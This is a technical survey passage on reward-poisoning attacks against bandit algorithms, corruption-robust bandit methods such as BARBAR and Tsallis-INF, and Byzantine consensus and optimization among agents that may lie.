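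Against UCB, the attacker needs a further margin Δ₀, because UCB's bonus for an arm keeps growing while the arm isn't pulled. UCB returns to the arm only when 3σ√(log t / N) exceeds Δ₀, where N now counts that arm's pulls. This limits the number of pulls to about 9σ² log t / Δ₀². With a wider margin, the attacker makes larger changes to the rewards but fewer of them. The total change to the rewards is of order log T against both algorithms.

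Jun and colleagues tested the attack on two arms with normally distributed rewards. In the ε-greedy test, the arms had mean rewards of 0.1 and 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learner explored with probability 1/t in round t. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. In 10,000 rounds, the learner pulled the inferior arm 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. The attacker never changes rewards from the inferior arm, which is its target, so it altered at most six rewards.

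The UCB experiment consisted of 100 trials of ten million rounds each. Under attack, the learner pulled the target arm in all but 2 rounds, compared with 156 rounds in total without the attack. The attack does not alter the reward from each arm's first pull, so the attacker changed only one reward. By round ten million, the bonus of an arm with two pulls reaches 3σ√(16.1/2), or about 8.5σ. To keep the average of two rewards that far below the target's average, the altered reward must be at least about 17 standard deviations below the target's average.

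The robust averages of the previous section would not prevent the ε-greedy result. Six false rewards are 0.06% of the data, but they may be nearly all the data on the better arm, and even a median fails when that much of its data is false. Niss and Tewari's limit on the share of false rewards for each arm would rule out this attack.

### The lowest possible cost

Jun and colleagues noticed that an attacker who knows T in advance can steer UCB to the wrong arm by changing the rewards by a total of order √log T. After an arm's first few pulls, the attacker lowers its average reward enough that the exploration bonus cannot make up the difference before round T. An attacker who changes only one reward must lower it by the true gap plus about 3σ√log T, which is about 1.2 for a million rounds, a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1.

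Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, achieved nearly the same rate without knowing T, by widening the margin exponentially with each pull of the arm. In a simulation with the values just given, this attack changed the rewards by a total of 1.3, compared with 23.6 for the attack of Jun and colleagues.

Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can do much better. Suppose two arms have normal noise and averages that differ by Δ. If T is large and the attacker changes the rewards by a total of less than Δ + 0.22σ√log T − 1, then with probability 0.9 the learner pulls the better arm more than T/26 times. The reason is that when the learner pulls the target for the last time in a successful attack, the target's bonus is almost zero. If the better arm has been pulled N times by then, the attacker must have lowered its average by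 about Δ + 3σ√(log T / N). This takes a total reduction of N times that amount, or NΔ + 3σ√(N log T), which is smallest when N = 1. The lower bound and Zuo's attack match up to constants and factors of log log T. Running the algorithm for 10¹² rounds instead of a million therefore raises the total change the attacker needs by only about 40%.

To steer ε-greedy to the wrong arm, an attacker needs total corruption of order log T. The algorithm explores at random, so the attacker cannot stop it from returning to the better arm and must offset the genuine reward from each return. UCB is easier to steer in this respect, because a single extreme reward can keep it away from an arm for millions of rounds.

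This weakness of UCB depends on rewards having no lower limit. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021), Rangi, Xu and colleagues require every reward, true or false, to lie between 0 and 1. UCB then pulls each arm at least log(t/2) times by any sufficiently late round t, whatever rewards it receives, or about 15 times in ten million rounds. They prove that an attacker must now change rewards by a total of order log T to deceive UCB. If the target arm's true average is above 0, this amount is also enough to deceive any algorithm with logarithmic regret, because the attacker can report 0 for every other arm.

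### Why efficient learning makes deception cheap

In the oracle attack, the learner receives the same rewards as it would from a genuine bandit in which A gives a reward of −0.2 and B gives 0. A good algorithm must settle on B in that bandit, so it also settles on B under attack. Its regret guarantee holds for the altered rewards but not for the true ones. No statistical test on the rewards can reveal the attack, because the attacked bandit and the genuine one produce the same data. Estimators cannot get below the error floor for the same reason, since two different situations can produce identical data.

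Tsuchiya and colleagues' bound on the difference between true and observed regret still holds here, because their total change includes changes to the payoffs of actions the learner did not take. In the apparent bandit, A's payoff is 1.2 lower in every round, which adds up to 1.2T. The attacker has to lower the payoff only when the learner pulls A, and low regret makes such pulls rare.

The attacker does not need to know which algorithm the learner runs. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) gives an attack that subtracts from the pulled arm's reward an estimate of the gap between its mean reward and the target arm's, plus a margin of error. The attack succeeds against any algorithm with logarithmic regret, again with total corruption of order log T.

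Deceiving a less efficient learner takes more corruption. With two arms and a constant ε of 0.1, ε-greedy pulls the arm that looks worse in 5% of rounds, however long it runs. In the example above, the oracle attack would then need a total corruption of 0.06T, so the average per round would no longer shrink toward zero as T grows. But the exploration that provides this protection also lowers the learner's reward when nobody attacks, because the learner still pulls the worse arm in 5% of rounds.

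*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves a general form of this trade-off. In its setting, each option has d numerical features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. If an algorithm guarantees regret of at most R on honest data, an attacker with a budget of order R/d can force its regret to grow in proportion to T. The best possible R is of order d√T, so algorithms that achieve it fail at a budget of order √T, which is about 1,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. An algorithm with a weaker guarantee on honest data, such as regret of order T^0.75, may tolerate more. The limit also applies to algorithms designed to resist falsified rewards, if they do not know the budget and the attacker sees each action before falsifying its reward.

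### What access the attacker needs

Jun and colleagues assume the attacker can read every action and reward and change any reward by any amount before the learner receives it. They argue that this is possible in large recommendation systems because separate components choose an item, record the user's response and update the algorithm. An insider, or an intruder who controls the connection between these components, could steer a news site's readers towards particular articles or a clinical trial's patients towards a particular treatment.

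Outsiders rarely have this access. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, call the assumption unrealistic for a restaurant platform, where nobody can keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real customers. A platform would also filter out or flag a rating far outside the permitted range, such as the one that deceived UCB in the simulation. In their model, the attacker can only add fake records with valid values, but can add them for any arm, whether or not the learner has just chosen it.

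Attacks still succeed under these restrictions. The attacker waits until a competitor has on the order of log T reviews, then adds enough reviews with the lowest rating to pull the competitor's average below the target's. For example, if a competitor averages 4 stars over 100 reviews, 100 one-star reviews lower its average to 2.5. UCB then avoids the competitor for a time that grows exponentially with its number of reviews, so the fake reviews can be a vanishing share of the total. The proof requires the lowest permitted rating to be clearly below the target's true average, since otherwise the attacker cannot make competitors look worse than the target.

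Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, remove this requirement but restrict the attacker further, allowing it to add fake records only to the data the learner has before making any choices. If the target's true average is close to the lowest possible rating, about two thirds of the fake records in the most efficient attack on UCB are favorable ratings of the target. Inflating the target's ratings resembles actual fraud more closely than lowering competitors' ratings does. The paper cites research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews.

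Adding fake high rewards for the target is feasible here because its average has to rise only slightly above the minimum, by an amount that shrinks as T grows. The attack still needs on the order of T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3) fake records. Ignoring constants, that is about 30,000 for two arms and a million rounds, compared with about 28 when the target's average is well above the minimum. But 30,000 is only 3% of the rounds, and this share falls towards zero as T grows.

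## Bandit algorithms designed to tolerate falsified rewards

An attacker can steer UCB and ε-greedy with little corruption because both algorithms nearly stop trying an option that looks bad. A learner can protect itself by waiting longer before it gives up on an option, or by retrying abandoned options at random. Lykouris and colleagues combined the two remedies in 2018, and later work has reduced the regret that both add. Against an adversary that must choose its corruptions before the learner acts, the best algorithms now lose an amount of order C on top of their normal regret, where C is the corruption budget, and no algorithm can avoid a loss of that order.

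### Wider confidence intervals

Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination. The learner pulls the arms in turn and keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average reward. After n pulls of an arm, the interval extends √(L/n) to either side, where L is a logarithmic factor that depends on the number of rounds, the number of arms and the acceptable probability of failure. When one arm's interval lies entirely above another's, the learner permanently discards the lower arm.

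Suppose a learner chooses between two arms over a million rounds. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, and otherwise the reward is 0. If the learner accepts a 1% chance of failure, L is about 19.8. With genuine rewards, the intervals separate after about 7,900 pulls of each arm, for a regret of about 790. If an attacker instead turns every success of the better arm into a failure, the learner discards that arm after about 320 pulls, when the attacker has used only about 190 units of corruption. The learner then loses 0.1 a round for the rest of the run, nearly 100,000 in total. It cannot recover because it never pulls the discarded arm again, so it never sees the genuine rewards that would correct the mistake.

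If the total corruption is at most C, it can shift an average of n rewards by at most C/n. Lykouris and colleagues therefore widen each arm's confidence interval to √(L/n) + C/n on either side. With high probability, the intervals then contain the arms' true means whatever the attacker does, and the learner therefore never discards the better arm.

Tolerating false rewards delays the learner in discarding the worse arm. With C = 500, the attacker can suppress the better arm's successes for about 830 pulls before the budget runs out. Each interval then still extends about 0.75 to either side, so the learner keeps both arms. Genuine rewards then dilute the false ones, and the learner discards the worse arm after about 30,600 pulls, with a regret of about 3,060.

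### Why the extra regret is of order C

Let Δ be the gap between the two means. The learner can tell the arms apart only once C/n falls to a fraction of Δ, which takes on the order of C/Δ pulls. Each pull of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, so the total added regret is of order C, regardless of Δ. In the example, the attack and the precaution together add about 2,270 to the regret, or 4.5 for each unit of corruption.

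An attacker who hides the difference between the arms gives a lower bound on the learner's loss. Turning one in six of the better arm's successes into failures lowers its apparent mean from 0.6 to 0.5. This uses 0.1 units of corruption a round on average, so a budget of C = 500 lasts for 5,000 rounds. The arms look identical during those rounds, so a learner with no other information picks the worse one half the time and loses 250, or C/2. Lykouris and colleagues make this argument for two arms whose means differ by 1, and it holds even if the learner knows C.

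A guarantee of order C is empty once C grows in proportion to T. With 0.1 units per round, or 100,000 over the million rounds, the same attack can hide the difference between the arms for the entire run, and the regret per round never falls. The algorithm with wider intervals stops being useful at a much smaller C. If it allows for C = 22,000, about 2% of the number of rounds, it keeps alternating between the arms for the whole run even if nobody attacks, because C/n is still 0.044 when each arm has had half a million pulls. Its regret is then 50,000, the same as from choosing an arm at random in every round.

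### Parallel copies that see less corruption

Wider intervals protect a learner only if C is known in advance, and they increase regret even when nobody attacks, from 790 to about 2,370 in the example with C = 500. Lykouris and colleagues limit this increase by running two copies of the elimination algorithm, one fast and one slow. In each round the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. They assume a weak adversary, which must fix its changes before this draw, so on average only one of its C units of corruption reaches the slow copy. With probability 99%, the slow copy receives at most 7.6 units in total while it is still comparing arms.

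The slow copy therefore needs intervals only slightly wider than usual. When it discards an arm, the fast copy must discard that arm too. If an attack has already made the fast copy discard the better arm, this leaves the fast copy with no arms, and the learner plays the arm that the slow copy has kept.

A learner that does not know C can run about log T copies, called layers, and choose layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. For C = 500, layer 9 is the first to see no more than about one unit of corruption, because 2⁹ = 512. Whenever a layer discards an arm, it removes the arm from all faster layers as well, a step called global elimination. The learner never has to find out which layer is the first reliable one. With K arms, and with probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most of order

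Σₐ [KC log(KT/δ) + log T] · log(KT/δ) / Δ(a)

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and Δ(a) is the gap between arm a and the best arm. With C = 0, this is worse than UCB's guarantee by only a logarithmic factor.

Lykouris and colleagues also show that regret must grow in proportion to C for any algorithm whose regret on honest data is of order log T/Δ, even when regret is calculated from the altered rewards. On honest data, such an algorithm pulls the worse arm only about log T/Δ² times, so it must go through a long stretch of rounds in which it pulls that arm only a few times. An attacker who makes the better arm look worse in every round before this stretch can keep the algorithm away from the better arm throughout the stretch. For suitable values of C, the algorithm then has regret of order C with constant probability.

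The upper bound has the right dependence on C, but multiplies C by K/Δ and logarithmic factors. In the two-arm example, the slow copy needs about 10,000 pulls of each arm to detect a gap of 0.1, but it runs in only one round in 500. Correcting the fast copy's mistake would therefore take about ten million rounds, and the run lasts one million.

### From a multiplicative to an additive cost

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, removed the factor 1/Δ from the cost of corruption. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never discards an arm permanently. The name stands for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It divides the run into epochs that become roughly four times longer each time, and in each epoch it does the following:

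1. It estimates every arm's gap from the rewards of the previous epoch alone.
2. It gives each arm a quota of pulls proportional to 1/gap², up to a cap that rises fourfold with each epoch.
3. In each round it draws an arm at random, with probability proportional to the arm's quota.

The random draws limit how far the attacker can shift an arm's average. Suppose the attacker changes one arm's rewards by a total of B during an epoch of N rounds. If the learner pulls that arm in 1% of rounds, it sees only about 1% of the corruption, or B/100, spread over about N/100 pulls. The arm's average therefore shifts by about B/N, however rarely the learner pulls the arm. An error of B/N in the estimated gaps can reduce the learner's reward by about B/N per round in the next epoch. That epoch lasts about 4N rounds, so the loss is of order B. Later epochs ignore these rewards, and the remaining effect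 dies out quickly.

In the worst case every arm contributes such a loss, which gives a regret of order

KC + Σₐ log T · log(K log T/δ) / Δ(a)

The new bound adds the regret due to corruption to the normal regret. Suppose there are ten arms, a million rounds and gaps of √(K/T), or about 0.003, which makes the problem about as hard as a bandit problem of this size can be without corruption. The new bound then stays close to its uncorrupted value until C reaches about √(T/K), or 316, while the layered algorithm's bound worsens as soon as C exceeds about 1.

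BARBAR's regret sometimes does include the factor K. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. If the attacker makes the good arm's rewards appear to be 0 for one whole epoch, all arms look the same, and BARBAR gives them equal quotas in the next epoch. Gupta and colleagues remove the factor in several special cases. For example, if the attacker corrupts only an initial stretch of unknown length, restarting ordinary elimination from scratch at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is enough.

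However, the algorithm's constants are large. With the published settings and a 1% failure probability, each of the two arms in the example starts with a quota of about 10,600 pulls, and the quotas remain equal for all million rounds even if nobody attacks. The bound describes how regret grows in very long runs, but it gives no useful guarantee for a run of this length.

### One algorithm for stochastic and adversarial rewards

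The algorithms above assume that rewards are random with fixed means, then add protection against corruption. Another approach starts from algorithms such as exponential weights, which keep regret low on any sequence of rewards. Under bandit feedback, however, their regret is of order √T even on honest random rewards, for which log T is possible. Earlier attempts to get both rates often began by assuming random rewards and switched permanently to a cautious algorithm if the rewards looked suspicious.

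Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, achieve both rates with one rule and no switch. Their algorithm belongs to a family called follow-the-regularized-leader, which favours the options with the best record but adds a term that keeps the choice spread out. Define an arm's loss as 1 minus its reward, and let L̂ᵢ be the estimated total loss of arm i so far. In round t the algorithm chooses the probabilities wᵢ that minimise

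Σᵢ wᵢL̂ᵢ − (4/ηₜ) Σᵢ √wᵢ, with ηₜ = 2/√t

The square roots keep every arm's probability of being chosen above zero. This probability falls roughly as the inverse square of the arm's estimated shortfall, which is slower than the exponential fall under exponential weights. After t uncorrupted rounds, an arm with gap Δ has a shortfall of about Δt and a probability of about 1/(Δ²t). For Δ = 0.1 and t = 100,000, that probability is one in a thousand. Over T rounds, these probabilities add up to about log T/Δ² pulls, which gives regret of the optimal order, log T/Δ. The algorithm explores less often over time but never stops, so an arm that an attacker has made to look bad can recover.

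For two arms, a short calculation shows how the algorithm copes with corruption. Let Q be its expected regret on the true rewards and R its expected regret on the observed ones, and let wₜ now be the probability of the worse arm in round t. The analysis limits R to roughly a constant times Σₜ √(wₜ/t). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most

√(Σₜ wₜ · Σₜ 1/t) ≈ √(Q log T / Δ)

because Q is Δ times the expected number of pulls of the worse arm. The two regrets differ by at most 2C, so Q ≤ R + 2C. Substituting this and solving for R gives a regret of order log T/Δ + √(C log T/Δ). Corruption therefore adds only a term of order √C to regret on observed rewards. It can still add 2C more to regret on true rewards. The algorithm does not need to know C, and for any rewards at all its observed regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1.

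The table gives approximate regret on true rewards in the two-arm example. The figures for Tsallis-INF are proven upper bounds on expected regret, and the others are estimates for a typical run under the attack that suppresses the better arm from the start.

| Algorithm | Must know C | Nobody attacks | Attack with C = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain elimination | No | 790 | 100,000 |
| Elimination with wider intervals | Yes | 2,370 | 3,060 |
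| Fast and slow copies | Yes | 950 | 100,000 |
| Tsallis-INF | No | 750 | 2,720 |

In experiments with unfalsified rewards, Zimmert and Seldin found that a refined version of their Tsallis-INF algorithm did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling, a popular Bayesian method, and much better than UCB. When the arms' mean rewards changed over time but the gap between them stayed the same, UCB and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while the regret of Tsallis-INF stayed logarithmic.

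The guarantee covers only expected performance, so individual runs can do worse, and the proof requires a single best arm. Auer and Chiang had already shown that no algorithm can have both the best expected regret on random rewards and the best high-probability guarantee on adversarial ones.

### Which regret matters to the user

The difference of up to 2C between the two regrets matters little when C is small, but when C is large, a learner can have low regret on observed rewards and still lose a lot of real reward. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and an attacker swaps the two rewards in a random half of the rounds. The learner cannot tell the arms apart, so over 1,000 rounds it picks each about equally often. In the 500 unaltered rounds, it collects about 250 less than the better arm would. In the 500 swapped rounds, it appears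 to collect about 250 more than that arm, whose observed reward is now 0. Its observed regret is therefore close to zero, although it has picked the worse arm about 500 times.

An advertiser whose campaign attracts bots cares about regret on true rewards, because a fake click never leads to a sale. Gupta and colleagues take the same view of click fraud and fake reviews. For a platform that charges for every click and never refunds the fake ones, observed regret might track short-term income better. If the platform must refund them, it shares the advertiser's interest in true rewards.

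True regret is also the right measure when a sensor fails, because the failure changes the recorded rewards but not the real ones. Suppose a factory uses a camera to learn which of two machine settings produces more items without defects, and the settings have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. If the camera records every good item from the better setting as defective for 1,000 rounds, the total corruption C is about 600, and a robust algorithm recovers with limited additional regret. But if the camera permanently lowers the better setting's recorded success rate by 0.15, C is 0.15T over T rounds. The learner then settles on the worse setting with low observed regret, and the factory loses an average of 0.1 good items per round indefinitely.

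A fault that affects both settings equally may do no harm even if it lasts forever. If the camera's readings drift but the difference between the settings stays the same, the case resembles the changing environment in the experiments above, and Tsallis-INF keeps its logarithmic regret. The budget C greatly overstates this fault's harm because it adds up every change to the readings.

Observed regret is appropriate when the altered reward is what people actually experience. Lykouris and colleagues mention a restaurant that becomes less pleasant during construction next door. The low ratings depart from the usual pattern, but the diners did have a worse time, and a recommendation system should count that.

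### Linear and contextual bandits

Recommendation systems usually use what they learn about one option to estimate the rewards of others. In the linear contextual bandits of the previous section, an option's expected reward is a weighted sum of its d features, and the available options can change from round to round. The learner estimates the weights by regression and picks the option with the highest plausible reward. Each observed reward, true or false, therefore affects the estimates for many options.

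A false reward does most damage when the option's features are unlike those seen before, since few genuine observations can counteract it. Without protection against such cases, earlier analyses obtained a corruption cost of order dC√T. He and colleagues reduce the influence of these observations. If u measures how uncertain the learner still is about the chosen option, its reward enters the regression with weight

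w = min(1, α/u)

A false reward of size c can then shift the estimate by at most αc, measured relative to the learner's uncertainty, and all false rewards together by at most αC. With α of order √d/C, this total is no larger than the effect of ordinary noise. The lower weights also slow down genuine learning, which adds regret of order dC. The result is

regret of order d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors

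For a million rounds, √T is 1,000, so corruption adds more regret than ordinary learning only when C is above about 1,000. The algorithm works even against a strong adversary and doesn't have to identify any false rewards, but it must be given C.

The factor d in the corruption term is unavoidable against a strong adversary. Suppose there are d unrelated options, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0. The adversary replaces the good option's reward with 0 the first C times the learner chooses it. The learner then sees only zeros until it has tried that option more than C times, which takes on the order of dC rounds because it doesn't know which option is good. A weak adversary must commit to its change before seeing the learner's choice, so it uses up its budget even in rounds when the learner picks another option, and the same budget lasts only C rounds. Liu and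 colleagues showed in 2024 that the corruption term against a weak adversary falls to √d·C.

These bounds assume that the true weights stay fixed. Di and Gu study the case where an adversary chooses new weights in every round and a strong adversary also corrupts the observed rewards. The best earlier regret bound for this problem was √(d³T) + dC. Their method achieves d√T + dC when C is known, which matches the rate for fixed weights. For general sets of options, the method has to work through a list that grows exponentially with d, and whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same regret remains open.

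Other results from 2026 show how the effect of corruption depends on the kind of reward. A weighted sum is a poor model of clicks, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) passes the weighted sum through a curve such as the logistic function. Its corruption term is of order dκC, where κ is the inverse of the curve's smallest slope. At a click rate of 1%, the logistic curve has a slope of about 0.01, so κ is at least 100 if any advertisement might have a rate that low. The paper's lower bound is only dC, so it remains unknown whether rare clicks make fraud that much more harmful.

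Kim and colleagues also warn against trusting an observation just because it is precise. An average over many page views has little random noise, so a statistical method would normally give it more weight, but the extra weight increases the damage if the source is dishonest.

*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) covers rewards with occasional extreme values and recovers the rate d√T + dC if the noise has finite variance. If only the noise's moment of order 1.5 is finite, the bound becomes d·T^(2/3) + d·T^(1/6)·C. After a million rounds, both terms are ten times larger than with finite variance, because extreme but genuine rewards make it harder to limit the effect of false ones.

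*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) extends the follow-the-regularized-leader approach to linear bandits. With finitely many options, its algorithm has logarithmic regret on unaltered random losses, regret of order √T on arbitrary ones, and additional regret of order √C in between. As with Tsallis-INF, the additional regret can be this low only because regret here counts the altered losses. With infinitely many options, order √C may not be achievable. Zhao and Tan construct a two-dimensional problem in which every algorithm has regret of at least order C^(2/3) when C is about √T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 100, compared with about 32 for √C.

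### The price of not knowing C

Protecting a learner against a strong adversary adds to its regret even when no rewards are falsified. To rule out that corruption of size C explains an arm's low rewards, the learner must pull the arm more than about C/Δ times, where Δ is the gap to be detected. If the rewards were not falsified, these pulls add about C to its regret. An algorithm that guarantees regret of at most R on uncorrupted data can therefore make only about R/Δ such pulls, and a strong adversary can make it fail with total corruption of about R. The limit of order R/d in the previous section is the version of this result for options with d features.

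He et al. show that a learner that doesn't know the corruption budget C can do no better than choose how much corruption to protect against. If it runs their algorithm with a guess C̄ in place of C, its regret is of order d√T + d·C̄ when C is at most C̄, but may be linear in T when C is larger. Setting C̄ = √T doesn't increase the order of the regret when rewards are uncorrupted, but it protects only against budgets up to √T, whereas a learner that knows C keeps sublinear regret for any budget that grows more slowly than T.

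A weak adversary facing a randomised learner does not know when the learner will next check the better arm, so it must plan a change to that arm's reward in every round. The oracle attack, which requires total corruption of only order log T from a strong adversary, would require 1.2 million from a weak one over a million rounds. If the weak adversary stops, the learner's occasional checks return genuine rewards and expose the error. BARBAR and Tsallis-INF therefore do not need to know C. He and colleagues report that a general conversion method by Wei and colleagues also gives regret of order d√T + dC for an unknown C in the linear problem, if C is the weak measure.

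Two 2026 papers on pricing determine how much such checks cost. A seller posts a price to each buyer and sees only whether the buyer accepts, and an attacker can falsify this answer in C rounds. Suppose false answers have convinced the seller that buyers will pay at most 0.5, when they would pay 0.8. Every later sale at 0.5 is consistent with the mistaken belief, so the seller must occasionally test a higher price. But if 0.5 is correct, each test loses a sale.

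The algorithm in *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (2026) narrows the buyers' valuation down to a small interval and then posts its lower end in one round. In the next round, on the s-th visit to that interval, it posts the upper end with probability

min{1, 4 ln(T/δ)/s}

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. A sale at the upper end shows that the estimate is too low. For a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the seller tests on each of the first 73 visits, but on fewer than 1% of visits after the ten-thousandth. If it stays at the same interval for all 500,000 visits, it makes about 720 tests. In general the number of tests is of order log² T.

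*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) studies buyers whose valuations depend on d features. When the seller knows C, the paper's algorithm has regret of order Cd + d² log T. In a simplified version, where the seller also learns whether its price was close to the buyer's valuation, the algorithm keeps 2C + 1 separate sets of past observations. At most C sets can contain a false observation, so the median of all the sets' lower estimates is a safe price. When the seller does not know C, the algorithm keeps a single set, tests its predictions at random, and starts a new set whenever a test contradicts them. This adds a term of order d log² T to the regret.

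They also prove that the log² T is necessary for any algorithm that does not know C, guarantees that corruption adds regret of at most order C, and fails with probability at most 1/T. Suppose a seller makes far fewer than log² T tests when buyers' true valuation is 1/2. If the run is divided into about log T periods, each many times longer than everything before it, then in at least one period the seller makes far fewer than log T tests. Now let the true valuation be 1. The attacker falsifies all s rounds before that period to make the valuation look like 1/2, then falsifies another s rounds at random within it. Each test has a constant chance of falling in a falsified round, so with probability above 1/T all of them do. The seller then loses at least 1/2 in nearly every round of the period, for a total loss many times the 2s rounds the attacker falsified. A seller who knows C needs only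 log T in place of log² T, so over a million rounds, not knowing C multiplies this part of the regret by about 14, ignoring constants.

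## Agents that must agree while some of them lie

False rewards can mislead a bandit algorithm, which chooses alone. In a group of agents that must settle on one answer, a dishonest member can also send different numbers to different agents, and the honest agents may then never agree, even on a wrong answer. In distributed computing, reaching agreement despite such members is called Byzantine consensus.

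Liu (2021), in *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*, lists three conditions that a solution must meet:

- agreement: no two honest agents decide on different values;
- validity: if all honest agents start with the same value, they decide on that value;
- termination: every honest agent eventually decides.

Agreement and termination together mean that the honest agents eventually settle on the same value. Validity is a weak form of correctness. If all the honest agents start with the same value, they must settle on it whatever the liars do, but if they start with different values, any outcome is allowed.

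### Why fewer than a third may lie

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that n agents who can all message each other can reach consensus when f of them are Byzantine if and only if n > 3f. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) add that exact agreement takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages.

Three agents cannot guarantee both agreement and validity if one of them may lie. Suppose agent B starts with 0, agent C starts with 1, and agent A lies, telling B that it holds 0 and C that it holds 1. B cannot rule out that C is the liar, in which case both honest agents hold 0 and validity requires B to choose 0. By the same reasoning, C must choose 1, so B and C disagree. Exchanging reports of what A said does not help, because when B reports that A claimed 0, C cannot tell whether A lied to B or B is lying about A. The same argument applies to larger groups with n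 ≤ 3f, with the agents divided into three sets of at most f each.

When one of four agents lies, the three honest agents can settle such disputes by majority. Each agent announces its value, and the others tell each other what they heard. If A sends conflicting values, B, C and D all end up with the same three reports about A and can apply the same rule to them. If A is honest and D misreports what A said, B still has two matching reports, one from A and one from C.

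### Minimising the honest agents' average cost

Agents often need more than agreement on some value. *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (Su and Vaidya, 2015) gives each agent i a convex cost function hᵢ(x), such as the cost of travelling to a meeting point x. The honest agents must all output the same x, which should minimise the average of their own costs. This is at least as hard as consensus, so it also requires n > 3f.

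Su and Vaidya prove that if even one agent may lie, no algorithm can minimize the average of the honest agents' costs for all convex costs, however many honest agents there are. Suppose four agents have costs (x − a)², where a is the agent's preferred point. They report a = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and one of them is lying. The average of the honest agents' costs is smallest at the average of their preferred points, so the right answer depends on which agent is lying.

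| Agent that lies | Honest agents' preferred points | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The one reporting 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| The one reporting 1 | 0, 2, 3 | 1.67 |
| The one reporting 2 | 0, 1, 3 | 1.33 |
| The one reporting 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |

The reports are identical in all four cases, so any algorithm must give the same output in each, and that output must be at least 0.5 away from 1 or from 2. The liar invents its cost function but otherwise follows the protocol, so more rounds of messages cannot expose it. Indistinguishable cases like these also cause the error floor for contaminated samples.

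### Trimming the extreme gradients

The agents can still limit the damage by ignoring extreme demands. The gradient of an agent's cost at x is its slope there. A positive slope means that the agent wants a smaller x, and a negative slope means that it wants a larger one. Su and Vaidya's first algorithm works as follows:

1. Each agent sends its whole cost function to the others by Byzantine broadcast, a protocol which ensures that all honest agents receive the same function from each sender, even a dishonest one.
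2. For each x, every agent calculates all n slopes and ignores up to f of the largest positive ones and up to f of the most negative ones.
3. Every agent outputs an x at which the remaining slopes add up to zero, using a fixed rule if there are several.

The honest agents do the same calculation on the same functions, so they agree. In the example, the slopes at x are 2x, 2x − 2, 2x − 4 and 2x − 6. Near the middle, the algorithm ignores the first and the last, and the other two add up to 4x − 6, which is zero at x = 1.5. This is halfway between 1 and 2, the smallest and largest possible right answers, so no other output has a smaller worst-case error.

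Suppose the liar is the agent reporting 3. If it reports 1,000 instead, the output is still 1.5. Whatever it reports, the output stays between 0.5 and 1.5.

In general, the algorithm's output x̃ minimises a weighted sum of the honest agents' costs,

Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ(x), with αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

where i runs over the set N of honest agents. The right answer would give all of them equal weight. Su and Vaidya prove that at least |N| − f honest agents have a weight of at least 1/(2(|N| − f)), where |N| is the number of honest agents. In the example, that means two of the three honest agents have a weight of at least a quarter. If the report of 3 is false, for instance, weights of one half on the agents preferring 1 and 2 give x̃ = 1.5.

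No algorithm can guarantee a nonzero weight to more than |N| − f agents. Suppose four agents report 1, 2, 2 and 4, and one of the reports may be false. Any weighted optimum lies within the range of the honest agents' preferred points. That range is 1 to 2 if the 4 is false, and 2 to 4 if the 1 is false, so the only output acceptable in both cases is 2. But if the 4 is false, an output of 2 gives no weight to the honest agent who prefers 1, and the right answer would have been 1.67, the average of the honest reports.

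When three of ten agents lie, the best algorithms guarantee some influence to at least four of the seven honest agents. A simpler algorithm that Su and Vaidya also analyse guarantees it to only two. Trimming can also reduce accuracy when nobody lies. If four honest agents prefer 0, 1, 2 and 9, the right answer is 3, but trimming gives 1.5 because the agents cannot distinguish an honest outlier from a liar.

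Two of Su and Vaidya's five main algorithms save memory and still achieve this weaker type of correctness guarantee, but the agents' running estimates do not converge under them.

### When the exact answer is possible

The impossibility result applies to convex costs in general, but some collections of costs are easier. Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, show that an algorithm can find the right answer despite f liars if and only if the costs satisfy 2f-redundancy. This condition requires the summed costs of any n − 2f honest agents to have the same minimum points as the summed costs of all honest agents.

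The four agents in the example fail the condition, because n − 2f is 2 and different pairs have different optimal points. In a second example, four sensors locate an object at (1, 2) on a map, and each measures the object's position along only one direction. Three honest sensors report x = 1, y = 2 and x + y = 3, while the fourth falsely reports x − y = 5. Each report describes a line on the map. The three honest lines meet at (1, 2), and any two of them determine that point, so the sensors are 2f-redundant.

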